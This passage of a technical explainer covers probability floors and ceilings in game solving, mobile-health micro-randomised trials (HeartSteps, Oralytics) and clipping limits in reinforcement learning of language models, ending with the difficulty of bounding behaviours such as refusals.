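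They measured exploitability, the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses in the game without minimum probabilities. The minimums hardly slowed learning at first. Exploitability then levelled off in each constrained run once the run had nearly solved its perturbed game, but it kept falling in the runs without minimums.

They also measured the worst regret at any information set, which is how much more the player could earn from that point on, assuming play has reached it. The policies learned without floors did poorly by this measure. In the larger game, their worst regret was about a hundred times that of the constrained policies. The best floors were between 0.005 and 0.01. With a floor of 0.001, play at rarely reached information sets improved slowly, and with 0.05 or 0.1, the forced actions kept the regret fairly high.

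In their smoothing paper, the same three researchers found the same best range in the larger game with a different algorithm, so the result doesn't seem to depend on CFR. Neither paper reports playing the policies against people or weak programs. The experiments show better decisions after a mistake, but they don't measure how many more chips a player would win from opponents who make mistakes.

### What the forced moves cost

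The next table shows why an intermediate minimum probability did best. It assumes that each decision offers three actions, one of them clearly the best. The last column gives the probability of reaching a situation that requires three actions from the opponent, each taken with only the minimum probability.

| Floor | At least one forced mistake in 4 decisions | In 10 decisions | Chance that the opponent makes all three unlikely moves |
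|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 2% | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.005 | 4% | 10% | 1 in 8,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 18% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 65% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 89% | 1 in 1,000 |

When floors are small, the expected loss grows roughly in proportion to both the floor and the number of decisions. It also depends on how bad the forced actions are. A uniform floor makes a player fold a certain winner as often as it makes them call with a slightly weak hand. A floor adds nothing to the loss if the player would already take the action at least that often, as with a regular bluff.

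Floors on the opponent's action probabilities help the player. In the game with two decisions, floors of 0.01 raise player 2's average result from 0 to about 0.05, because player 1 sometimes has to stay. A real opponent may not make these mistakes, so a good result in the perturbed game can hide the loss caused by the player's own floors.

Removing the floors after training and playing the free policy f works in the game with two decisions, but it can distort a policy that relies on exact frequencies. Suppose the right bluffing rate is 10% and the floor on each of three actions is 0.05. The free policy bluffs only (0.10 − 0.05)/0.85, or 5.9%, of the time, so an opponent could profit by folding more often when the player bets. With a floor of 0.005, the free policy bluffs 9.6% of the time, which does much less harm.

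### Shrinking the floors

Selten's definition requires floors that shrink to zero. *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games* (Farina and Gatti, 2016) showed that linear programming can find the exact limit in zero-sum games, but the floors in the programme have to be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent accurately. *Practical Exact Algorithm for Trembling-Hand Equilibrium Refinements in Games* (Farina, Gatti and Sandholm, 2018) made exact solutions practical for games with tens of thousands of positions, far fewer than full poker has.

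For larger games, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm suggested lowering the minimum probabilities during training. They warned that doing so too fast would probably lose the good play in rare situations, while doing so too slowly could stop exploitability from falling. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò, 2022) presented the first step-by-step learning algorithm that provably reaches a perfect equilibrium. It combines shrinking minimum probabilities with a form of entropy regularisation whose temperature must shrink faster than they do.

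For example, in the game with two decisions, a floor of 0.01 on the probability of staying means that collecting earns player 2 only 0.05 more on average than waiving. At a temperature of 0.1, the reward for randomness outweighs this difference, and player 2 collects only about 62% of the time. If the temperature stays at ten times the floor as both shrink, this percentage does not rise. In deeper games, the chance of reaching a situation can be as low as the floor raised to the power of the number of moves, so the temperature has to fall below a power of the floor.

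In tests on small card games, Bernasconi and colleagues' algorithm achieved average regret across information sets orders of magnitude lower than that of standard algorithms. Its exploitability was lowest in the simplest game, about equal to CFR's in Leduc, and higher in Goofspiel, a bidding game.

*Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lowers the floors as regret falls instead of on a fixed schedule. In the larger Leduc game, the floor starts at 0.1 and halves whenever the worst regret at any information set falls below a threshold, which then halves too. Seven halvings bring the floor below 0.001. In four types of game, this gave both low exploitability and good play in rare situations. Fixed floors of 0.1 left exploitability high, and with fixed floors of 0.001 the worst regret did not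 improve in one version of Goofspiel.

In *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, Farina and Sandholm propose a one-sided equilibrium in which the minimum probabilities represent only the opponent's mistakes. This suits a program that always carries out its chosen action, because it needs to prepare for human mistakes but not its own.

Ganzfried's algorithm lets both players make mistakes but makes worse mistakes rarer. At each decision, an action must be at most ε times as likely as any better one. With three actions and ε = 0.1, his construction gives probabilities of about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.009, from best to worst. The designer doesn't need to rank the actions beforehand, because the permitted set includes policies for every order, and the best policy in the set gives the worst action the smallest probability. The algorithm finds the exact limit as ε goes to zero, in time polynomial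 in the size of the game.

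## Floors and ceilings on messages in health trials

Minimum probabilities let a poker program learn to play situations that would otherwise hardly ever come up, and designers of some health apps use them for a similar reason. In a trial of an app that sends health prompts, an algorithm learns when a prompt helps, and researchers want to measure how much. The researchers need to see what happens both with and without a prompt, so they keep the probability of sending one between a fixed minimum and maximum.

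By the filling rule, the best permitted policy sends a prompt with the ceiling probability when the prompt is worth sending and with the floor probability otherwise.

### Walking suggestions in HeartSteps

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk more. Its first trial lasted six weeks and gave 37 inactive adults a fixed 30% chance of getting a suggestion at each of five times a day. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) used the data to design a learning algorithm for a second trial, which lasted 90 days per person and enrolled people with mildly raised blood pressure.

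The five times match each participant's morning commute, midday, mid-afternoon, evening commute and after-dinner period. The state includes the person's location, the temperature, their recent steps, how much their steps at that time of day have varied over the past week, and how much they use the app. It also includes a "dosage" that tracks recent messages. From one decision to the next, the dosage shrinks by 5%, then rises by 1 if the app has sent any suggestion in between. The reward is the logarithm of the step count over the next 30 minutes.

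The algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which chooses an action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. An algorithm that is 70% sure a suggestion would help sends it 70% of the time. HeartSteps sets a stricter test, because frequent suggestions lose their effect. The immediate benefit has to exceed η, an estimate of the future reward lost by raising the dosage. The algorithm then clips the result:

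$$\pi(\text{send}|s) = \min\bigl(0.8,\ \max(0.1,\ \Pr(\text{benefit} > \eta))\bigr)$$

The probability of sending a suggestion is therefore always between 10% and 80%. The algorithm updates its estimates every night, separately for each participant.

The 2019 paper gives early results for eight people. In the half hour after each decision time, they took 125 more steps on average than in their first week, when they wore the activity tracker but got no suggestions. Seven of the eight improved. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the suggestions rather than the rest of the app.

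For the eighth participant, the estimated benefit fell below zero, but the algorithm kept sending suggestions with a probability of 20% to 40%. Liao and colleagues thought this was probably too often. It happened because the estimate was still uncertain. The 10% floor had no effect, since the probability never fell that low.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, studied a HeartSteps trial with 91 users. Because the algorithm chooses at random, its estimates can drift in a way that looks like learning. To check for this, they reran the algorithm on simulated users for whom there was nothing to learn, and compared the resulting patterns with those from the trial. This tests whether the algorithm adapted to the trial's users, not whether those users walked more. The trial's main health result does not seem to have been published by late 2026.

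*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports a much larger trial of another app, which gives some idea of what to expect. Among the 7,711 people analysed, the group with a learning algorithm averaged 6,282 steps a day in the first month, and the control group averaged 6,050.

### Brushing prompts in Oralytics

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of Oralytics, an app that works with a sensor-equipped toothbrush. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 dental patients in Los Angeles. The algorithm decided whether to send each patient a prompt before their usual brushing times, twice a day for 70 days. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven patients, leaving 72 for analysis.

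The state has four features: whether it is morning or evening, how well the person brushed over the past week, how many prompts they received in that week, and whether they opened the app the day before. Brushing quality is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus any seconds of excessive pressure, up to a maximum of 180.

*Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a contextual bandit, which uses the current state but doesn't model how its actions affect later states. To account for prompts losing their effect, the designers subtract a penalty from the reward for sending one to a person who has recently had many. The penalty applies above a prompting rate of about 80% for everyone, and above about 50% for people who already brush well.

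Oralytics also uses a form of Thompson sampling, but with one model for all participants, which it updates every Sunday. Its limits are 0.2 and 0.8, and it builds them into a smooth curve instead of clipping:

$$\rho(x) = 0.2 + \frac{0.6}{1 + c\,e^{-0.515x}}$$

Here x is the benefit of a prompt in seconds of brushing, after subtracting any cost. The algorithm has a probability distribution over x, so it averages ρ(x) over that distribution. The result gets close to the limits but never reaches them. Trella and colleagues intend a benefit of zero to give a probability of 0.3. This requires c = 5, the value in their plot's caption, whereas the value of 3 in their text would give 0.35. With c = 5, a benefit known to be 5 seconds gives a probability of 0.63, and one known to be 10 seconds gives 0.78.

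The smooth curve makes the trial easier to replicate. If prompts make no difference, the probability of sending one may never settle under ordinary Thompson sampling, because small chance differences determine whether the algorithm favours sending. One run of the trial could end with prompts 15% of the time and another with 75%. With the curve, both would settle near 30%. In simulations, *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) found that a smooth rule supported replicable analyses better than ε-greedy, with comparable reward.

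After the trial, Trella and colleagues examined what the algorithm had learned in 16 states. They compared the algorithm's estimates for each state with those from 500 simulated trials in which prompts had no benefit in that state. The algorithm had learned that prompts worked in the evening for people who had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that they did not work in the morning for people who brushed for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. In a third state the estimates also rose over time, but this was probably chance.

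The trial's primary aim is to find out whether sending a prompt improves brushing compared with not sending one, according to its registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*. That result does not seem to have appeared yet either. A follow-up trial with 230 people has a listed start date of January 2026 and completion date of September 2027, according to Tundra Space's copy of its registry entry, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*.

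### Why the probability must stay away from 0 and 1

Suppose the researchers want to know how long people brush after a prompt. They can't just average the sessions that followed one, because the algorithm sends more prompts in some situations than in others. The usual correction is to divide each result by the probability of the prompt:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{A_i R_i}{\pi_i}$$

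Here n is the number of decisions, R is the brushing time, π is the probability of sending a prompt, and A is 1 if the app sent one and 0 otherwise. If the probability was 0.2, a session after a prompt has a weight of 5, because it stands for itself and for four similar sessions without a prompt. At 0.01 the weight is 100. At 0 no session follows a prompt, and at 1 every session does, so in either case no amount of data would show the prompt's effect in that state.

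The Oralytics data show what a weight of 100 would do. People didn't brush at all after 48% of decisions and otherwise brushed for 131 seconds on average, so the overall average was about 69 seconds. If a state comes up 140 times and the probability of a prompt is 0.01, there is a 24% chance that the app never sends one. If it sends exactly one and the person then brushes for 131 seconds, the estimate is 131 × 100/140, or about 94 seconds. If the person doesn't brush, the estimate is zero. At a probability of 0.2, there would be about 28 prompts, and a single 131-second session would add less than 5 seconds to the estimate.

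To measure the effect of a prompt, the researchers need the difference between the average results with and without one. If the probability is constant and the results have variance σ², the variance of the estimated difference is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\pi(1-\pi)}$$

The last column of the table uses this formula to compare how many decisions a trial needs for the same precision.

| Probability of sending | Weight of a session after a prompt | Expected prompts in 140 decisions | Decisions needed, relative to a probability of 0.5 |
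|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 70 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 28 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.4 | 25 |

Lowering the floor on the probability of a prompt from 0.5 to 0.2 has little effect on the amount of data needed, but below 0.1, each halving of the floor nearly doubles that amount. The amount grows in the same way as the ceiling approaches 1, because sessions without a prompt become rare.

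Liao and colleagues' second reason for the limits is to keep the algorithm learning. In the first HeartSteps trial, the suggestions lost some of their effect over time. If an algorithm stopped sending them to someone who had grown tired of them, it would collect no data on whether they had started to work again. With a floor of 0.1 and five decisions a day, it still sends one every two days on average.

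But the floor doesn't guarantee that the HeartSteps algorithm will adapt quickly, because the algorithm gives old and new data equal weight. Each decision provides information in proportion to π(1 − π). Suppose the algorithm sends suggestions half the time for 20 days, concludes that they don't help, and drops to the floor. It then takes about 56 days to collect as much new information as it already had, and by then the 90-day trial is nearly over. An algorithm that gradually discounted old data would adapt faster with the same floor.

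The weights are also correct only if the recorded probability matches the actual chance that the phone delivers a prompt. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, treat a probability outside the limits as a fault of the highest severity, and report that the Oralytics team never detected one. Early in the trial, however, other software sent blank schedules to some participants' phones. Those participants had no chance of a prompt, despite the algorithm's floor, so the team had to document which decisions were affected. When the system couldn't build a schedule from the algorithm's policy, it sent prompts with a probability of 0.5, which kept the data usable.

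### Choosing the limits for statistical power

The HeartSteps and Oralytics teams chose their limits by judgement. *Power Constrained Bandits* (Yao, Brunskill and colleagues, 2020) instead calculates such limits from the statistical power a trial needs, meaning its chance of detecting an effect that exists.

In the simplest case, a prompt has the same effect d at every decision. With N people, T decisions each and noise of variance σ², their limits are

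$$\pi_{\min} = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-4\Delta}}{2}, \qquad \pi_{\max} = \frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\Delta}}{2}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{c\,\sigma^2}{N\,T\,d^2}$$

These are the two solutions of π(1 − π) = Δ. The constant c depends on the desired power and the acceptable false positive rate. For the common choice of 80% power and 5% false positives, c is about 7.85. The next table gives the limits for 20 people with 90 decisions each.

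| Effect, in standard deviations of the noise | Δ | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.26 to 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | None |

In the last row, even a constant probability of 0.5 would give too little power, and the trial would need at least 35 people. By this formula, a trial that has enough power with a floor of 0.1 also has enough with a ceiling of 0.9. The HeartSteps ceiling of 0.8 is therefore stricter than the formula requires, given the trial's floor.

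Yao and colleagues prove that the power reaches the target as the number of people grows, no matter how the algorithm chooses probabilities within the limits, even if its choices make the effect as hard as possible to detect. But the proof assumes the designers have estimated the effect and the noise correctly. If they plan for an effect of 0.2 and the true effect is 0.15, an algorithm that always stays at one of the limits has a power of only about 56%.

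When limits change an algorithm's choice, researchers must also decide what it should learn from that decision, much as they must with interrupted agents. Clipping the probabilities is enough for some algorithms. For others, Yao and colleagues propose that the algorithm learn only from decisions where the final action matches its own choice, while the researchers keep all the data. In a second method, the app sometimes reverses the algorithm's choice at random, and the algorithm records its original choice. This makes the results of the recorded choices more random, and in tests it led to too much exploration.

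Yao and colleagues tested the limits on 1,000 simulated trials modelled on HeartSteps, with 20 users over 90 days. Without limits, none of the three learning algorithms reached 80% power. With them, two had about 80% and the third had nearly as much as a policy that sent messages half the time. For that third algorithm, the limits reduced walking by around 100 steps a day. Leaving an important feature out of the model of the effect did more damage, reducing one algorithm's power to around 40% even with limits.

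### The cost of a permanent floor

An algorithm without a floor can stop sending prompts once there is strong evidence that they don't help. Its average loss per decision then shrinks towards zero. With a floor of L on the probability of an action that is worse by d, the expected loss is at least L × d at every such decision, no matter how much the algorithm has learned.

This shows up in the guarantee Yao and colleagues prove for the method that drops data. If the original algorithm loses at most R(T) over T decisions compared with the best policy, the new one loses at most

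$$R(\pi_{\max}T) + (1-\pi_{\max})\,T$$

with rewards scaled so that a wrong choice loses at most 1. Suppose R(T) is √T and the ceiling is 0.8. After 100 decisions the two terms are about 9 and 20, but after 10,000 they are about 89 and 2,000. Yao and colleagues also compare their algorithms with the best policy within the limits. That is a fair test of learning, but it leaves out the cost of the limits themselves.

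Under the HeartSteps floor, someone who never benefits from a suggestion still gets about 45 of them over 90 days, if they are always available. In Oralytics, such a person gets about 28 prompts in 70 days because of the floor, and someone who always benefits misses about 28 because of the ceiling. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for a separate HeartSteps trial, describes a lower sending probability as a break for people who have stopped responding, though with a floor they can still get some messages.

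Unhelpful suggestions can also make later ones less effective. HeartSteps also sends messages to people who have been sitting for a long time, and its designers assume a 20% chance of one between decisions. Those messages alone would keep the dosage at about 4.0. The floor on walking suggestions raises it to 5.6.

An unwanted notification does little harm, so this seems acceptable in a trial that lasts a few months and could improve the app for many later users. The same floor is harder to justify in a permanent service. Over 140 decisions per person, a service with 10,000 users and a floor of about 0.001 could measure the average effect as precisely as a trial with 72 people and a floor of 0.2. A floor of 0.001 would be too low to detect changes in one person, so a service that adapts to each user separately would still need a higher one.

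### When the app must not send anything

Some messages would be dangerous at any frequency, so a floor on their probability would be misplaced, as it would be for stepping off a cliff. Two of the five HeartSteps decision times fall during the commute. If someone drives at both times every day for 90 days, they would receive about 18 suggestions while driving under a floor of 0.1.

HeartSteps avoids this by removing the choice when sending a suggestion would be unethical or impossible, for example when the phone's sensors indicate that the person might be driving. The availability indicator in the state is then 0, the app sends no walking suggestion, and the algorithm leaves that decision out when it estimates the benefit of sending one. The limits of 0.1 and 0.8 apply only when the person is available. The trial therefore can't measure the effect of suggestions on drivers, but nobody needs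 that estimate because the app should never send them suggestions.

The rule depends on the sensors. If they miss one drive in 20, the driver in this example appears to be available at 9 of the 180 commute times. Over those 9 drives, the app would send about one suggestion at the floor probability and about seven at the ceiling.

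## Limits on how fast a language model's token probabilities change

The limits on health messages stay the same for a whole trial. Developers of language models mostly limit how far each round of training can shift a probability from its latest value, so the allowed range changes as the policy does.

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model is a policy whose state is the prompt plus the text so far, and whose action is the next token. It chooses from roughly 100,000 tokens, most of which have almost no chance of being picked at any given point. When developers train a model on maths problems, the reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

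In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for this training, the model writes several answers to each problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether or not that token helped.

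GRPO takes its limit on updates from PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For each token a with advantage A, training maximises

$$\min\bigl(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr), \qquad r = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a|s)}$$

Here π_old is the policy that generated the answers, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint. If the advantage is positive, the objective increases with the ratio up to 1 + ε and is constant after that. If the advantage is negative, lowering the ratio below 1 − ε does not increase the objective any further. The usual value of ε is 0.2.

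Some limit of this kind seems necessary. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues' agents averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

### A soft ceiling that moves

Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability above (1 + ε)π_old or lower it below (1 − ε)π_old, but it doesn't guarantee that the probability stays within that range. All tokens share the same network weights, so an update meant for one token can push another past its limit. The objective is flat there, so it provides no gradient to bring the second token back. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that PPO often fails to keep the ratios of new to old probability within the range, and that in some tasks they have reached 40.

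Clipping also has no effect on the first update after the model writes new answers, because every ratio is then exactly 1. It applies only to the tokens that appear in those answers, so it does not limit how much the probabilities of other tokens change.

The limit moves because each round starts from a new π_old. A token with probability 0.01 that rises to its limit every round passes 0.5 after 22 rounds. A ceiling set by a fixed base policy, like the quantilizer's, would still apply after any number of rounds.

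### The same ratio for rare and common tokens

With ε = 0.2, training rewards an increase in a token's probability from 0.01 only up to 0.012. The limit has no effect on increases for tokens that start above about 0.83, because it is then greater than 1. For a token at 0.9, for example, the limit is 1.08.

The lower limit is uneven too. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 multiplies it by 100, which is far outside the range, but moves only about a thousandth of the total probability. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves nearly a fifth of the total, but multiplies it by about 0.81, which is inside the range.

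### Entropy collapse

During this kind of training, a model's entropy often falls close to zero, which is called entropy collapse. The model then gives nearly the same answer every time, so it seldom finds a better one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models for 2,400 steps each. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps.

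They explain the fall in entropy through the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. Reinforcing a token that is already likely lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. A trained model's likely tokens are usually good ones, so entropy falls on average.

The upper limit adds to this because it mostly restricts rare tokens. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, giving an entropy of 0.33. If the common token does well, its probability can rise to 0.99 in one round without reaching the limit, and the entropy falls to 0.06. If the rare token does well, training rewards an increase only up to 0.12, and the entropy rises to just 0.37.

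Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on random rewards to separate the effect of clipping from that of the reward. The usual limits still lowered entropy, even though the models had nothing to learn from the rewards. Their analysis shows that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. With both set to 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect.

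This effect of clipping depends on one token being dominant at most points in a text. In a model Park and colleagues examined, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of points before training and at 92% after 360 steps. Clipping did not have this effect in an untrained network with random weights, where all tokens are about equally likely.

Clipping only partly explains the fall in entropy, though. When Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under real ones. Cui and colleagues also saw entropy fall steadily in a run without clipping.

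### Raising only the upper limit

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a widely used training recipe, raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. It left the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

Under the usual limit, the entropy of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, drops quickly, and some groups of answers become nearly identical. With the higher limit, entropy stays higher and the answers are more varied. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, as techniques were added one after another.

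| Training method | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring answers cut off for length | 36% |
| + higher upper limit | 38% |
| + mild penalty for overlong answers | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + skipping problems with all answers right or all wrong | 50% |

The higher limit contributed 2 of the 20 points, or less than one extra problem out of 30. Adding the techniques in another order might have changed its share.

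A small effect is plausible, since a token with probability 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 in one round instead of 0.012. The difference compounds, so the token could pass 0.5 in 16 rounds rather than 22.

Later tests of the higher limit gave mixed results. Cui and colleagues found that it raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 38.6 to 38.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 47.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model. It helped early in training, but performance later levelled off and declined. Park and colleagues removed the upper limit for another 7-billion-parameter model. The extra entropy gave the model more ways to reach an answer, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, but its average accuracy hardly changed (38.0% and 38.2%).

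Cui and colleagues propose limiting updates on the few tokens that reduce entropy most. The top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. The 32-billion-parameter model's average score was 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov.

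### Limits that depend on the token

Two methods from 2026 replace the fixed ratio. Qi and colleagues limit the absolute change in a token's probability. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit δ on how far the whole distribution over tokens may move, then calculates the highest and lowest probability this allows for each token. It measures the movement with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

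The next table gives the highest probability that each rule rewards in one round. The absolute limit of 0.05 is an example. The last column uses the δ of 0.05 that Li and colleagues recommend, with the divergence measured from the old policy to the new one.

| Old probability | Ratio limit, ε = 0.2 | Ratio limit, ε = 0.28 | Absolute limit of 0.05 | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
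| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.06 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | No limit | No limit | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Both newer rules give rare tokens much more room, and both restrict a token at 0.9, which the ratio limits do not.

Li and colleagues tested BandPO on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On every model, BandPO had a higher average accuracy across three maths competitions than GRPO with either ratio limit. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 17.6% with the usual limit and 20.5% with the higher one, and BandPO scored 22.0%. That model's final entropy was about 0.2 with BandPO and 0.02 with GRPO at the usual limit. When the researchers loosened BandPO's limit on common tokens to match the higher ratio limit, its accuracy fell on all four models. The tighter limit on common tokens therefore seems to matter as well as the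 looser one on rare tokens.

Qi and colleagues tested this more directly. Starting from the higher ratio limit, they removed the limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing just the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing just the lower limit sped up learning at first, but then entropy collapsed and performance dropped. Removing both gave fast and stable learning. This suggests that raising the upper limit alone may not be enough, because the probabilities of rare tokens also need to be able to fall further.

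They also traced the instability in one set of runs to at most 0.5% of updates. These updates reduced the probability of a token in a wrong answer by more than 0.5, and blocking them was enough to keep training stable.

### Useful rare tokens and noise

Some rare tokens are worth protecting, such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that ordinary GRPO training gradually removed low-probability uses of these words. But many other rare tokens are noise, such as "cost" or "fine" in the middle of a proof. When Huang and colleagues added an entropy bonus, these irrelevant words became more common and performance collapsed even sooner than with plain GRPO.

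The size of the vocabulary makes a uniform floor impractical. With 100,000 tokens, a floor of 0.00001 on each would use up all the probability and make the policy uniformly random. Even a floor of one in a billion would make 1 token in 10,000 a random choice, on average. An answer of 1,000 tokens would then have about a 10% chance of containing at least one randomly chosen token.

Huang and colleagues therefore filter the tokens first. They discard any token whose probability is at most 2% of the most likely token's, and share its probability among the rest. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.7, the cut-off is 0.014, so the filter keeps "wait" at 0.03 and discards "cost" at 0.001. A penalty then pulls the policy towards the filtered distribution. It applies only where a rare token that passed the filter appears in a below-average answer, because training would otherwise lower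 that token's probability.

This works as a soft floor, but the floor moves as the policy changes, and a token that falls below the cut-off is no longer protected. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 60.2% on five maths benchmarks, 2.7 points more than with the best earlier method tested.

Filtering tokens by meaning is harder than filtering them by probability. *POPE* (2026) describes how a higher upper limit can fail on hard problems, where correct answers are rare. The higher limit lets training raise the probabilities of the tokens in those answers further, but a few updates are not enough to learn a whole solution. The tokens that gain most are often words like "Wait" and "maybe", and the model becomes less sure of its usual next steps without learning the right ones. Huang and colleagues want to protect these same kinds of words, so a designer can't tell from a word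 alone whether making it more likely will help.

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that rewarding one rare token can also raise the probabilities of others. A language model computes probabilities from a score for each token. Reinforcing a token raises its own score and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability, so the most probable token's score falls the most. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. A large update that reinforces the second, with a step size of 1, changes them to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The third token's probability nearly doubles, although that token did not appear in any successful answer.

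Rare tokens already have a large influence on training. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient about four times as large as the full gradient, so the other tokens cancelled much of it. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) argues that updates from rare tokens can overwhelm equally important updates from common ones. By that argument, the usual upper limit does some good by restricting updates to rare tokens.

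High entropy is not a reliable sign of good training either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods and found that their ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 71% of MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. The accuracy of a model of the same size trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, describes better results with Clip-Cov, which kept entropy between about 0.73 and 0.64 and slightly improved accuracy on simpler questions. The method's success seems to depend on the model and the task.

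### From tokens to behaviours

No published method seems to set an explicit minimum or maximum on how often a language model refuses a request, asks for help or does anything else a designer could name. The methods above either limit how fast probabilities change or select which tokens to protect by their probability rather than their meaning.

Bounding a behaviour is harder because a behaviour is a large group of possible texts. As Qi and colleagues note, the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To get the probability of a behaviour B, we add this up over every response y that counts as B:

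$$\Pr(B|x) = \sum_{y \in B}\ \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and y_t is the response's token number t.

Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests of a certain kind. It starts 30% of its replies with "Sorry", all of them refusals, and another 10% are refusals that start differently. A designer who wants fewer refusals puts a ceiling of 1% on the probability of "Sorry" as the first token. If the probabilities of the other first tokens rise in proportion, refusals fall only to about 15%. If the reward favours refusing, further training can bring refusals back to 40% or more through "Unfortunately" or "I can't help with that" without breaking the ceiling on "Sorry".

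A floor fails in a similar way. The model can satisfy a 20% floor on "Sorry" by writing "Sorry for the confusion, here is the answer" and never refusing. It can also begin with an ordinary sentence and refuse in the next one, where a floor or ceiling on the first token has no effect.

Limiting how much each token's probability changes doesn't limit the change in a behaviour's probability to the same degree either, because the ratios multiply along a response. If each token in a 20-token refusal becomes 1.2 times as likely, the whole refusal becomes about 38 times as likely. A refusal that the model gave once in 1,000 responses could rise to nearly 4% in one round, with every token inside its limit. The same compounding weakens the guarantee of a quantilizer that acts at every step. GSPO, one of the methods in Huang and colleagues' comparison, clips the ratio for whole responses instead of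 tokens, but each response is only one wording of the behaviour.

A designer could instead treat the whole response as the action and set a lower or upper bound on the probability of a group of responses, such as refusals. A second model would label each response as a refusal or not, and a learned bonus or penalty, like DualCRL's, would bring the share of refusals within the bounds.

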